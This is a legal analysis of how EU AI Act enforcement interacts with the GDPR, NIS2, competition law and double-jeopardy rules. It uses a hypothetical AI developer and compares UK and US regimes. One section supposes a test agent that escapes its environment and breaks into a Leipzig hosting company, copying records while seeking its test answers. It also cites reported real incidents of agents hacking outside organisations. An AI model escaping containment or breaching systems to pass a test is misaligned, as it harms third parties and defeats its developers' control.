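The study is weaker on costs. Graux and colleagues relied on legal analysis and a review of existing literature. They promise "quantitative key findings" in their introduction, but neither the executive summary nor the annex gives a figure for the cost of the overlaps. They infer from the legal texts that duplicated and unclear duties "deter uptake, delay time to market" and hurt small firms most. The inference is plausible, since small firms have fewer lawyers than large ones. They also admit that the Act was too new for definitive evidence of its effects.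 Its high-risk rules still don't apply. The study didn't cover copyright, consumer law or liability, so it supports no conclusion about those fields.

Graux and colleagues describe a July 2025 letter in which 45 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone enforcement and simplify the rules. In a related report, the companies' initiative complained of unclear risk categories and too little guidance on whether a company counts as a provider or a user of AI. Both complaints concern the AI Act itself, and the AI Office can address them without interpreting other laws. At about the same time, 52 civil society organisations, experts and academics opposed any delay, especially without credible evidence that it was needed.

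The legislature postponed the high-risk rules, but only at the last moment. A company that had spent two years preparing for August 2026 had little reason to think the change made the law more predictable.

### Two assessments of one recruitment program

The best-known overlap concerns impact assessments, in which an organisation works out in advance whom a system might harm. If a public hospital in Porto starts using Aldwin's program in January 2028 to rank applicants for nursing jobs, it will have to carry out two of these assessments.

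Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights. Automated ranking of job applicants normally meets that test. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain deployers of high-risk systems. These include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*).

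The two laws define "high risk" differently. Under the GDPR, the hospital has to consider the actual use, its likely effects and their severity. Under the AI Act, the program is high-risk mainly because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. If a chain of shoe shops used the same program, the classification would be the same, but the chain would need only the data protection assessment because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services.

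| Question for the hospital | Data protection assessment | Fundamental rights assessment | Does it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the program do, and why? | The processing and its purposes | The hiring process, and how long and how often the program will run | Mostly |
| Who could suffer harm, and how? | Risks to the rights of the people whose data it uses | Risks to each category of people and group affected | Mostly |
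| What will the hospital do about the risks? | Safeguards and security measures | Steps if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Partly |
| Is the use of personal data necessary and proportionate? | Yes | No such question | No |
| Which people will oversee the program? | No specific question | A description of human oversight | No |
| Must it ask applicants for their views? | Where appropriate | No such duty | No |
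| Who sees the result? | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, with few exceptions | No |

A hospital clerk would therefore describe the recruitment process and list many of the same risks twice, for two different readers. The AI Act already lets the hospital avoid some of this repetition. Under Article 27(2), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the hospital may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or on one that Aldwin has carried out. The law firm Freshfields notes that the new assessment must complement any existing data protection assessment, and since July 2026 deployers have been expressly allowed to reuse parts of the existing one.

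DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* shows how this could work. The 64-page form begins with one description of the project, the data, the AI system and the people involved. It then covers whether each assessment is necessary before turning to the data protection questions. The hospital would write the shared part once but would still have to satisfy two laws.

An update to the program is harder to handle. If Aldwin issues a new version that ranks applicants differently, Graux and colleagues find it unclear whether the hospital has to redo both assessments. The hospital did not make the change and may not understand it. The laws partly settle the question. Article 27(2) requires an update when the deployer considers that something in the assessment has changed, and the GDPR requires a review when the risk changes. The hospital's main difficulty is practical, because it has to learn enough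 from Aldwin to notice a change.

The AI Office has drafted the official form with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and volunteers will test the form on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. The duty starts on 2 December 2027.

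The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), so it covers the same topics as the middle column of the table, and the repetition remains unless deployers can import answers. The Commission's examples of what the accompanying explanatory notice covers are who must carry out the assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the AI provider's duties. They do not include the link to the data protection assessment. A field where the hospital could attach the relevant pages of its earlier assessment would remove much of the copying without requiring the AI Office to rule on the GDPR.

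Shortening the form also has a drawback. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, argues that the duty already covers too few organisations and has minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for affected people to take part in the assessments. If the hospital could answer every question by copying from a document written for data protection lawyers, it might never consider whether the program ranks nurses with foreign diplomas too low. That is a reason to merge the descriptions but keep separate the questions that only one law requires.

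### Guidance that no court has to follow

A template helps because the AI Office is explaining its own law. Even then, guidelines can give examples but can't replace vague words in a statute with precise ones. The Commission published guidelines in 2025 on what counts as an "AI system", a term that decides whether the Act applies, and Graux and colleagues still see considerable uncertainty in practice.

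A regulator that gives guidance on law enforced by another body can also give companies false assurance. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight forwarders had agreed on prices. A law firm had told them this was lawful, and an Austrian cartel court had classed the arrangement as a minor cartel under national law. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the decision protected them from a fine under EU competition law. National competition authorities have no power to declare that conduct complies with the EU ban on cartels, so the courts won't protect companies that rely on such a declaration (in legal terms, it creates no legitimate expectation).

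The AI Office has no power to declare that a company complies with the GDPR either. If Aldwin relied on Commission guidelines that allowed it to store flagged chats for a year, and the Irish authority then accepted only ninety days, Aldwin could argue that the Commission has more standing in EU law than an Austrian court. But in *Schrems* the Irish authority had to examine a complaint despite a binding Commission decision, and guidelines bind far less than a decision.

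The guidelines might reduce Aldwin's fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court held that authorities may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. Following the Commission's published advice is some evidence of care. Aldwin would still have to delete the chats, and users who suffered damage could claim compensation.

A mistake in guidance also spreads to the developers who follow it. If guidance wrongly endorsed keeping chats for a year, most developers would do so and be in breach. Without that guidance, some would keep chats for only three months, and fewer would be in breach.

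Readers may take more assurance from an official-looking text than its author intended. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers on these assessments. The note carries the Commission's name, but also a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance and that reviewers may assess very similar projects differently. A hospital manager who finds the note through a search engine may overlook the disclaimer, which a careful lawyer would read.

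The AI Office can still give Aldwin real certainty about how it will act itself, because its own guidelines bind it to some extent. For instance, it could state that it would not penalise anyone under the AI Act for deleting an ordinary flagged chat after ninety days. But a statement about what the GDPR permits is only a forecast of what other bodies will decide. Such a forecast is useful if it cites a judgment of the Court of Justice or a published position of the EDPB. If it rests on the office's own reasoning, it deserves about as much weight as a good law firm's opinion, though companies will probably give it far more.

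### Who should give the answer

Even if guidance reduces doubt, the AI regulator shouldn't necessarily be the one to give it. Bogucki and colleagues wanted the legislators to fix the text, while Graux and colleagues want regulators to act first, and to do so jointly. For six of their eight GDPR entries, they recommend guidance or templates that the EDPB and the AI Office would produce together, so the body responsible for the GDPR would have agreed to every sentence about it.

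Their other proposals go further. In the medium term they would simplify the test for high-risk systems. They would also borrow "block exemptions" from competition law, so that a deployer using a system in a standard way would be exempt from some duties if it took listed precautions. The Porto hospital and a hundred others could then use the ranking program without each having to write nearly the same assessment. Such an exemption would help them more than any guidance, but it would require a change in the law.

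They imagine general digital laws in the long run, with no separate AI Act and one regulator in each country with a chamber for each subject, but they call this naive in the short or even medium term. They also propose that national regulators refer important questions to the EU level for a single opinion that overrides differing national ones. That would settle the differences, but in data protection the Charter's guarantee of independence limits who could give such an opinion. Another idea is EU accreditation that would give companies "a limited shield against noncompliance claims". This offers some immunity as well as certainty, and needs a separate justification.

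The argument is strongest for copyright, where no other authority can answer Aldwin's question about website terms and the AI Office's view may be the only timely one. Even there, the office only needs to state which signals it will expect developers to follow when it carries out its own enforcement, as Measure 1.3 of the code does.

### Who asks for legal certainty

People invoke legal certainty for opposite purposes. The 45 companies used it to ask for more time and fewer rules. Sirpa Rautio, who directs the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), used it to defend the duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. She said in an FRA press release that doing so "creates legal certainty for businesses", and that simplification should not come at the expense of those rights. The report she was presenting draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, so it can't show whether assessments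 make companies' legal position more predictable.

A consultation on the EDPB's guidelines on the Digital Services Act and the GDPR gives a more systematic picture. It ran from 12 September to 31 October 2025 and drew 33 responses. The EDPB's report lists 12 from business associations, 6 from companies, 5 from non-governmental organisations, 4 from public authorities, 4 from academic institutions, 1 from a professional association and 1 from a private individual.

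Businesses sent more than half the responses and focused on how the guidelines would work in practice, especially for automated decisions, online advertising and age checks. Non-governmental organisations wanted stricter standards on profiling and the protection of minors, and clear limits on surveillance technology. In describing these groups, the EDPB uses the words "legal certainty" only for the public authorities, who wanted to avoid conflicting enforcement and make it easier for data protection authorities to cooperate with the national bodies that enforce the Digital Services Act.

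This is weak evidence of general opinion. The respondents chose to take part, the EDPB itself summarised their responses, and they were commenting on platforms rather than AI models. Four authorities are also too few to generalise from. But their worry is closer to the legal principle than the businesses' requests were, because a company that receives contradictory orders can't foresee the consequences of obeying either.

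The consultation was also a test of something close to what developers ask of the AI Office. The EDPB was explaining how data protection law interacts with the Digital Services Act, which other bodies enforce. Several respondents complained that it had not cooperated enough with the European Board for Digital Services, in which those bodies sit. The EDPB then met that board and changed the text. In the final guidelines, it addresses, for instance, whether a very large platform should keep a user on a feed without profiling until the user chooses otherwise, a point the European Board for Digital Services had raised. It also accepts that a platform may have a legal ground outside the Act for storing a user's age, which respondents had said platforms needed to do to adjust a child's settings as the child grows up.

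## How authorities divide the work and coordinate

The AI Act is meant to arrange cooperation between regulators in advance, so that cooperation does not depend on complaints in a consultation. It gives some cases to a single authority and requires other authorities to share documents. Where neither is enough, the authorities must write guidance together.

### What only the AI Office supervises

Letting only one authority decide prevents conflicting decisions. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. It also has sole authority over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Without the reference to corporate groups, a provider could move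 its chatbot to a subsidiary in a country whose authority it preferred.

National authorities keep some systems even if one company made both the system and the model:

- systems related to products under the safety laws that the Act lists, such as medical devices
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply
- systems that police or border authorities provide, and those that financial institutions provide in direct connection with their financial services
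- systems for the administration of justice, for instance to help judges research the law

In most of these fields a specialised authority already supervises the sector.

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers Aldwin but not its customers. When the hospital in Porto starts ranking nurses with Aldwin's program, the AI Office will supervise the program, assuming it runs on Aldwin's own model, and the Portuguese authority will supervise the hospital. If the program keeps ranking nurses with foreign diplomas at the bottom, the AI Office will examine whether Aldwin tested its data properly, and the Portuguese authority will examine whether the hospital's staff checked the rankings. Both need to find out why the program ranks them this way, and they could reach opposite conclusions. Article 75 requires national authorities to assist the AI Office but has no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

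A national authority that suspects Aldwin itself of breaking the AI Act can only ask the AI Office to investigate. The request has to name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions that Aldwin may have infringed. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will use its powers, giving reasons if it will not. If it uses them, it must report major developments, which under recital 34 include a decision to open proceedings, a fine or the withdrawal of a system.

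The deadline applies only to the answer, not to the investigation. Four months is a long time if the chatbot is giving teenagers dangerous advice. In the meantime, the national authority seems to have no power of its own under the Act, though it or another authority may be able to act under consumer law. The Act provides no appeal against a reasoned refusal. The AI Office's capacity is therefore important, because nobody else can enforce the Act against Aldwin if the office is too busy. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported shortly before August 2026 that the unit about to police the most advanced models had 36 people.

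The competence is exclusive only for the AI Act, so the Irish data protection authority keeps its own power over the chatbot.

### Sharing documents without merging cases

Article 77 of the AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies, request any documentation created or kept under the Act if they need it for their own mandate. Originally, the article covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and the authorities asked companies directly. Since July 2026, that limit no longer applies, and the authorities send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if it doesn't have them. This should stop a company from giving two authorities different accounts of the same system.

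Suppose the Irish authority wants to see how Aldwin used applicants' health data to test its ranking program for bias. The AI Office is the market surveillance authority for that program, so the request goes there. But Article 75a(8) lets the office use information from its investigations "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Aldwin could argue that this keeps its test records out of a GDPR case. The better reading is that sharing them is one of the Act's purposes, because Article 77 mentions exchanging information to enforce other EU legislation. No court has decided the point. The Irish authority can avoid the argument by asking Aldwin for the records under its GDPR powers, which recital 36 confirms it keeps.

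Article 77 is less useful for models. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for AI systems, but it supervises general-purpose models under a different part of the Act. So the Irish authority probably can't use Article 77 to get the safety report that Aldwin sends the AI Office about a model under the code of practice.

The Act does not expressly require the AI Office to consult data protection authorities before it closes a case. Under Article 75b, the office can end an investigation by making a company's promises legally binding. If Aldwin promised to log conversations, the promise would not bind the Irish authority, which might object to the logs. The general duty to cooperate in Article 77 gives the office a good reason to consult the Irish authority first.

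A stricter rule on information applies where the AI Act overlaps with the Digital Services Act. Suppose Aldwin's gallery of users' images grows past 45 million monthly users and the Commission designates it as a very large platform. The Commission would then enforce both laws against the gallery, through different departments. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, it may use information gathered under one law for the purposes of the other only if the company agrees. The recital also makes the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining AI built into the platform, so that Aldwin does not start out facing two unrelated inquiries into the same risks.

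The consent rule protects a company from having its answers in one case used in another. It probably does not require officials to ignore what they have read. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's competition files as evidence, but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could treat it as a reason to open their own case. If the same applies here, the department in charge of platforms could ask Aldwin for the documents again under its own law, and the rule would delay the Commission somewhat but deprive it of little evidence.

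Member states share information through the AI Board, where each has one representative and the European Data Protection Supervisor is an observer. At the board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, national officials exchanged experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The board also endorsed new rules under which it will elect its chair for two years. It can keep 27 authorities from interpreting the AI Act differently, but unlike the European Data Protection Board under the GDPR, it cannot issue binding decisions in disputes. Data protection authorities also have no seats on it.

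### Guidelines that two bodies write together

None of these mechanisms determines what two laws require together. The best model for that is the guidelines on the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the GDPR that the Commission and the EDPB endorsed in October 2025. EDPB's *DMA and GDPR* (2025) describes them as the first guidelines the two bodies had prepared jointly.

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", the largest platforms through which other businesses reach their customers, and the Commission enforces it. Article 5(2) forbids gatekeepers to combine personal data from different services unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented as the GDPR defines consent. The Commission therefore has to interpret the GDPR to apply the article, and a data protection authority might interpret it differently. The joint text explains what a valid choice looks like and also covers app stores,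 moving data between services, access requests and messaging services that have to work together. The two bodies ran a single public consultation, which closed on 4 December 2025, and planned to write the final version together and each adopt it.

This procedure solves the problem of mandate. The AI Act and the GDPR allow the same arrangement, because Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how the Act relates to other EU law, and Article 70 of the GDPR tasks the EDPB with writing guidelines on data protection. When both bodies adopt one text, a company doesn't have to ask which of them had the authority to write a particular sentence. A national data protection authority remains independent in each case, although it would need a good reason to depart from a text its own board had adopted.

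A weaker alternative is for one body to write the text alone and consult the other, as the EDPB did for the Digital Services Act. In the final version, the EDPB asks that data protection authorities help draft codes of conduct under the Act. The same request would make sense for the next version of the AI code of practice, because the code's monitoring measures lead companies to process personal data.

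### The long wait for guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR

The EDPB announced in October 2025 that it was working with the AI Office on joint guidelines about the AI Act and data protection law. MLex's *EU Commission, data regulators face uneasy collaboration on AI Act, GDPR interplay* reported that the two sides had decided to "closely cooperate" after tensions.

The expected date then moved several times. In November 2025 Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, expected the guidelines early in 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026 an EU official told MLex that work on them would not wait for the legislature to finish amending the two laws, and that a draft for consultation would follow in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia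 wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could come soon and a final text by the end of the year.

No public draft is known to have appeared by early December 2026. A consultation like the one on the DMA takes about eight weeks, so a final version will almost certainly not appear this year.

The delay has had one advantage, because a text from the spring would have described the old rule on bias testing and the old Article 77, both of which the Omnibus replaced in July. But a text published now may also go out of date. In *EU AI Act*, a map of the two laws updated in late October, Fazlioglu (2026) still finds tension and inconsistency between them and expects further changes from a second omnibus that amends the GDPR. If the authors wait until the law stops changing, Aldwin may wait for years.

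Roccia reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said at a conference in Dublin that the guidelines are expected to cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may also confirm that an organisation can put its data protection assessment and its fundamental rights assessment in one document. The Porto hospital would welcome that, though the amended Article 27 already requires the AI Office's template to let it refer to sections of its data protection assessment. The list does not clearly include the questions that trouble Aldwin most, which are the legal basis for scanning chats and how long to store them.

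In April 2026 the Commission and the EDPB agreed to write another joint text, this time guidance on competition law and data protection, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bodies unite to dissect overlap between competition laws, data privacy rules*. It will cover how each area of law affects the other, including cases in which competition considerations affect how the GDPR applies. The guidance could settle some of what *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* left vague, such as what makes a GDPR finding necessary and how long an objection can hold up a case. It would be worth Aldwin reading even if the company never dominates a market, because the answers to those questions would be the best available guide to how an AI regulator should behave.

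### The United Kingdom's forum of regulators

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. A 2023 government white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, within the statutes they already enforce. If Aldwin's chatbot recommended savings accounts to British users, the Financial Conduct Authority might treat that as financial advice, the data protection regulator could ask about the users' data, and the Competition and Markets Authority could check the advertising. Ofcom, the communications regulator, might get involved if users could share the chatbot's answers with one another.

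These four make up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The competition authority, the data protection regulator and Ofcom set it up in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum has no legal powers. Its members publish a yearly work plan, share technical staff and write joint papers.

Its AI and Digital Hub, a one-year trial that opened in 2024, let a company with a new product submit a question that touched on several regulators' rules and receive one informal reply from all of them. This comes close to what Aldwin's lawyers want from the AI Office, and it keeps regulators within their mandates because each answers only for its own law. However, informal advice doesn't bind the regulators, and a service that answers questions one at a time can help only a small number of companies.

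Nobody in the forum can settle disagreements between its members. Parliament partly filled this gap for competition with a 2024 statute, which requires the competition authority to consult the other regulators before it uses its digital markets powers in a way likely to have a material adverse effect on their work. The forum also can't create a mandate that no member has. An agent's escape from a British laboratory might breach data protection or criminal law, but no member may order the developer to improve its test environment simply because the model is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but does not regulate them.

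### Three American bills

In the United States, the states have passed laws on advanced AI ahead of Congress, so a federal regulator would have to fit in with state laws. Three major proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

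| | FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
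| Likely effect on liability | State courts get no federal standard to apply | Approval becomes evidence of care | Developers become liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

A federal law that leaves stronger state laws alone sets a minimum. If one of the bills passed, Aldwin's American business would answer to the new regulator, which could not excuse it from reporting critical incidents to California. This protects people in states with strict laws, but it does not prevent the conflicts that exclusive competence prevents in Europe. Suppose the federal regulator told Aldwin to keep an incident secret while it repaired a flaw, and a state required publication. A general clause preserving state law would not settle which requirement Aldwin had to follow. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute's savings clause did not stop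 federal law from displacing a state rule that actually conflicted with it.

The hardest liability question the MONITOR Act raises is whether a developer can use the government's approval of a model as a defence when the model injures someone. American courts have answered this question both ways for medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal approval of a heart catheter barred the patient's claims under state law, because the statute on medical devices expressly displaced different state requirements. The statute on drugs had no such clause for prescription medicines, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) a patient could sue over a warning label that the federal agency had approved. A bill that leaves state law in place looks much more like the law on drugs. Aldwin could show the approval to a jury but probably couldn't have the case dismissed.

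The SAFE AI Act would set a liability rule in the statute, so the courts would award compensation while the regulator supervised. This divides the work more clearly than asking the regulator to decide who pays. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

The FRONTIER Act interferes least with existing liability law. The new regulator could still block a dangerous model, but state courts would apply their own standards of care to developers.

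All three bills may soon have to be reintroduced, because any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Uuk notes that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which should help Trahan and Schiff, both Democrats.

### When an AI agent breaks into another company

Suppose Aldwin is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model in a closed environment. The model, running as an agent, gets onto the internet and breaks into a cloud hosting company in Leipzig, where it copies customer records while looking for the answers to its test. The case resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

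The agent needs no special category in law. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act considers that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents. Because Aldwin built both, the AI Office is the only authority that could act under the AI Act, if the Act applies. Other authorities come in through other laws:

| Law | Who must tell whom | How quickly | Who may investigate |
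|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Aldwin tells the AI Office about a serious incident and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; within five days under the code of practice for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office |
| GDPR | The hosting company tells the customers whose data it holds; they tell their data protection authorities, and the people concerned if the risk is high | The authorities within 72 hours | The authority in Saxony for the hosting company; the Irish authority leads on Aldwin |
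| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | The hosting company tells Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, if the incident is significant | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 | The BSI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of any software whose flaw the agent exploited tells the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A warning within 24 hours | Market surveillance authorities for that Act |

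Most of these duties fall on the victim. None of the four laws clearly requires Aldwin to tell the hosting company, which may not know that its systems were breached. Aldwin should do so at once, and German tort law may oblige it to, but the legislature could easily have made the duty explicit.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a software maker to report a flaw that a "malicious actor" has exploited. This leaves a gap when an agent breaks in while looking for test answers, because the agent has no criminal purpose in the ordinary sense and nobody at Aldwin wanted the break-in. The maker should still report the flaw, since it is just as dangerous whoever found it.

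Under NIS2, the BSI must inform the data protection authority if it learns of a breach of the directive's security duties that may involve personal data. The directive contains no such duty towards the AI Office, which did not exist when the directive was adopted in 2022. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point through which a company could file its reports under several of these laws. The hosting company would then have fewer forms to file, but each authority would still run its own investigation.

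### Does the research exemption stop the AI Office?

Aldwin had not released its experimental model, so it would argue that the AI Office has no authority over the test under Article 2(8), which exempts work on a model before it reaches the market. The Commission faces the same argument in its first important case.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but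 the office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

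The AI Office probably cannot avoid the exemption by arguing that an agent's attack on a real company counts as testing "in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check conformity, and Aldwin planned no such trial.

The timing of other duties gives the office a better argument. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of one life cycle, whether or not the model is already on the market. On that view, if Aldwin's agent ran on an improved version of the model behind its chatbot, the test concerned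 a model already on the market, and Article 55 required Aldwin to assess and reduce the model's risks. If the agent ran on a wholly new model, Aldwin's argument from Article 2(8) would be strong, and the guidelines could not override it.

It also matters whether Aldwin was only testing the model or had begun to use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines models that a company uses internally, for example to write code or to help train a successor. He says it is an open question whether the Act covers them, but finds several routes by which it could. One is that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union, though this may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only in San Francisco. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, concludes that internal use falls under the Act unless the company developed and deployed the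 model solely for scientific research. So if Aldwin's engineers in Dublin already relied on the experimental model every day, the exemption would be much harder to claim.

A narrow exemption also burdens people who have never lost control of an agent. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, could come under the Act without realising it. Defining research narrowly enough to bring Aldwin's internal test under the Act might bring them under it as well. The argument based on the model's life cycle avoids this problem, since few university groups sell a model with systemic risk.

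Whatever the answer, the exemption limits what the AI Office can call an infringement, but the office can still ask about Aldwin's dangerous tests. Aldwin already sells a model with systemic risk, and the way it runs those tests is relevant evidence of how it controls that model's risks. If the escaped model was entirely new and Aldwin had used it only in tests, the office might have to close its case. The Irish authority could continue, because Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other EU law.

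## Several penalties for the same conduct

If both the AI Office and the Irish authority find against Aldwin, each may fine it. EU law limits this through *ne bis in idem*, the principle that public authorities may not try or punish anyone twice for the same conduct. Article 50 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees this protection once a court or authority in the EU has finally acquitted or convicted someone.

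### What counts as punishment

Article 50 refers to criminal proceedings, but a large administrative fine can count as criminal whatever the statute calls it, even though neither the AI Office nor the Irish authority is a criminal court. Under the test in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* (2022), the nature of a penalty depends on how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the penalty could be. Tielemans, in *Sanctions under EU GDPR and recent data regulations*, expected fines under the GDPR and the newer digital laws to meet this test. In September 2023, Agence Europe reported that the Court had applied the Article 50 principle to consumer-law fines of a criminal nature.

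The principle does not cover compensation, because compensation repairs harm. Aldwin would have to pay the photographer and Jonas on top of any fine. An order to delete a model is probably not a punishment either, however much it costs the company. The same is probably true of the daily payments the AI Office can impose to make a company obey its decisions about AI systems. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, those payments can reach about €1.4 million a day.

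The principle also protects only the person already tried. A fine on Aldwin would not stop a prosecutor from charging its chief executive.

### Why a different aim does not change the facts

In 2010 the Belgian postal company bpost stopped giving firms that collect mail from many senders a discount on their total volume and instead based discounts on each sender's volume. The postal regulator considered this discriminatory and fined bpost €2.3 million in July 2011. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position with the same discounts. A Brussels court later annulled the postal regulator's fine, which gave bpost a final acquittal. Article 50 applies after a final acquittal just as it does after a conviction.

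The argument for the competition authority's fine was that postal law opens up the postal market, whereas competition law protects competition in general. The Court's earlier competition cases supported this argument, because they applied the rule against double punishment only if both laws protected the same legal interest. In *bpost* the Court dropped that requirement because the protection cannot vary from one member state to another, or from one field of EU law to another. Keeping the requirement would also let a legislature multiply the punishments for one act by passing several laws with different aims.

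Whether two penalties punish the same conduct depends on the facts, which must be identical and not "merely similar". The facts are identical if the same person is responsible and the events are inextricably linked in time and space.

### When two punishments are lawful

The aims of the two laws matter later, when a court asks whether there is a justification for punishing twice. The Charter allows limits on its rights if a law provides for them and they are necessary for a recognised public interest. The two penalties must come from different legislation and may not pursue the same objective. The Court then set three conditions:

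- Clear and precise rules must let a company predict which conduct can attract both penalties, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities must have coordinated their proceedings sufficiently and conducted them close together in time.
- The penalties, taken together, must correspond to the seriousness of the offence.

Two authorities can therefore lawfully punish the same conduct only if they coordinate. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), the later authority infringes the ban on double jeopardy if these conditions are not met. A court could annul the AI Office's fine solely because the Office never consulted the Irish authority, even if Aldwin had plainly broken the AI Act.

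The conditions are not especially strict. The Court found the two Belgian decisions, issued 17 months apart, close enough in time because competition cases are complex and the proceedings had partly run in parallel. It considered a Belgian law on cooperation between the authorities a suitable framework for coordination, provided the Brussels court confirmed the law's content. The size of the competition fine did not by itself show that the combined penalties were disproportionate.

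On the same day, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Nordzucker* (C-151/20), which concerned a sugar cartel. The German competition authority had fined the producer Südzucker €195.5 million in 2014. Its decision mentioned a telephone call in which Südzucker had complained to its rival Nordzucker about deliveries in Austria, and the Austrian authority brought its own case. According to the Court's summary, two authorities that punish the same facts under the same ban on cartels pursue the same objective, so the duplication cannot be justified. But the facts include the territory concerned, so Austria remained free to act if the German decision punished only the cartel's effects in Germany. The law firm Binder Grösswang reports that the Austrian Supreme Court later found that the offences were not identical.

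*Nordzucker* matters when national authorities supervise an AI system. If the Portuguese authority fined the Lisbon travel agency because its assistant deceived customers in Portugal, the Spanish authority could still fine the agency for deceiving customers in Spain, but it could not punish the Portuguese deception again, even with a small fine.

### What the Digital Omnibus adds

The original AI Act asked member states to respect *ne bis in idem* when setting penalties (recital 168, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*). Two recitals of the Digital Omnibus also address the subject.

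Recital 15 concerns the bans on sexual images that the Omnibus added to Article 5. The banned conduct is often also a crime, and the bans do not prevent prosecution. But where the AI Act penalty is itself criminal in nature, member states must ensure respect for *ne bis in idem*, the principle that no one should be tried or punished twice for the same conduct. Suppose a man in Lyon runs a "nudification" website as a sole trader. If the French authority has fined him and the fine is final, a prosecutor who charges him over the same images would have to meet the conditions in *bpost*.

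Under Recital 32, on AI in very large platforms, the authorities that enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act should exchange views regularly. To keep the total proportionate, they should also take into account any final fine on the same provider for the same conduct under "other Union or national rules", a phrase broad enough to include a GDPR fine.

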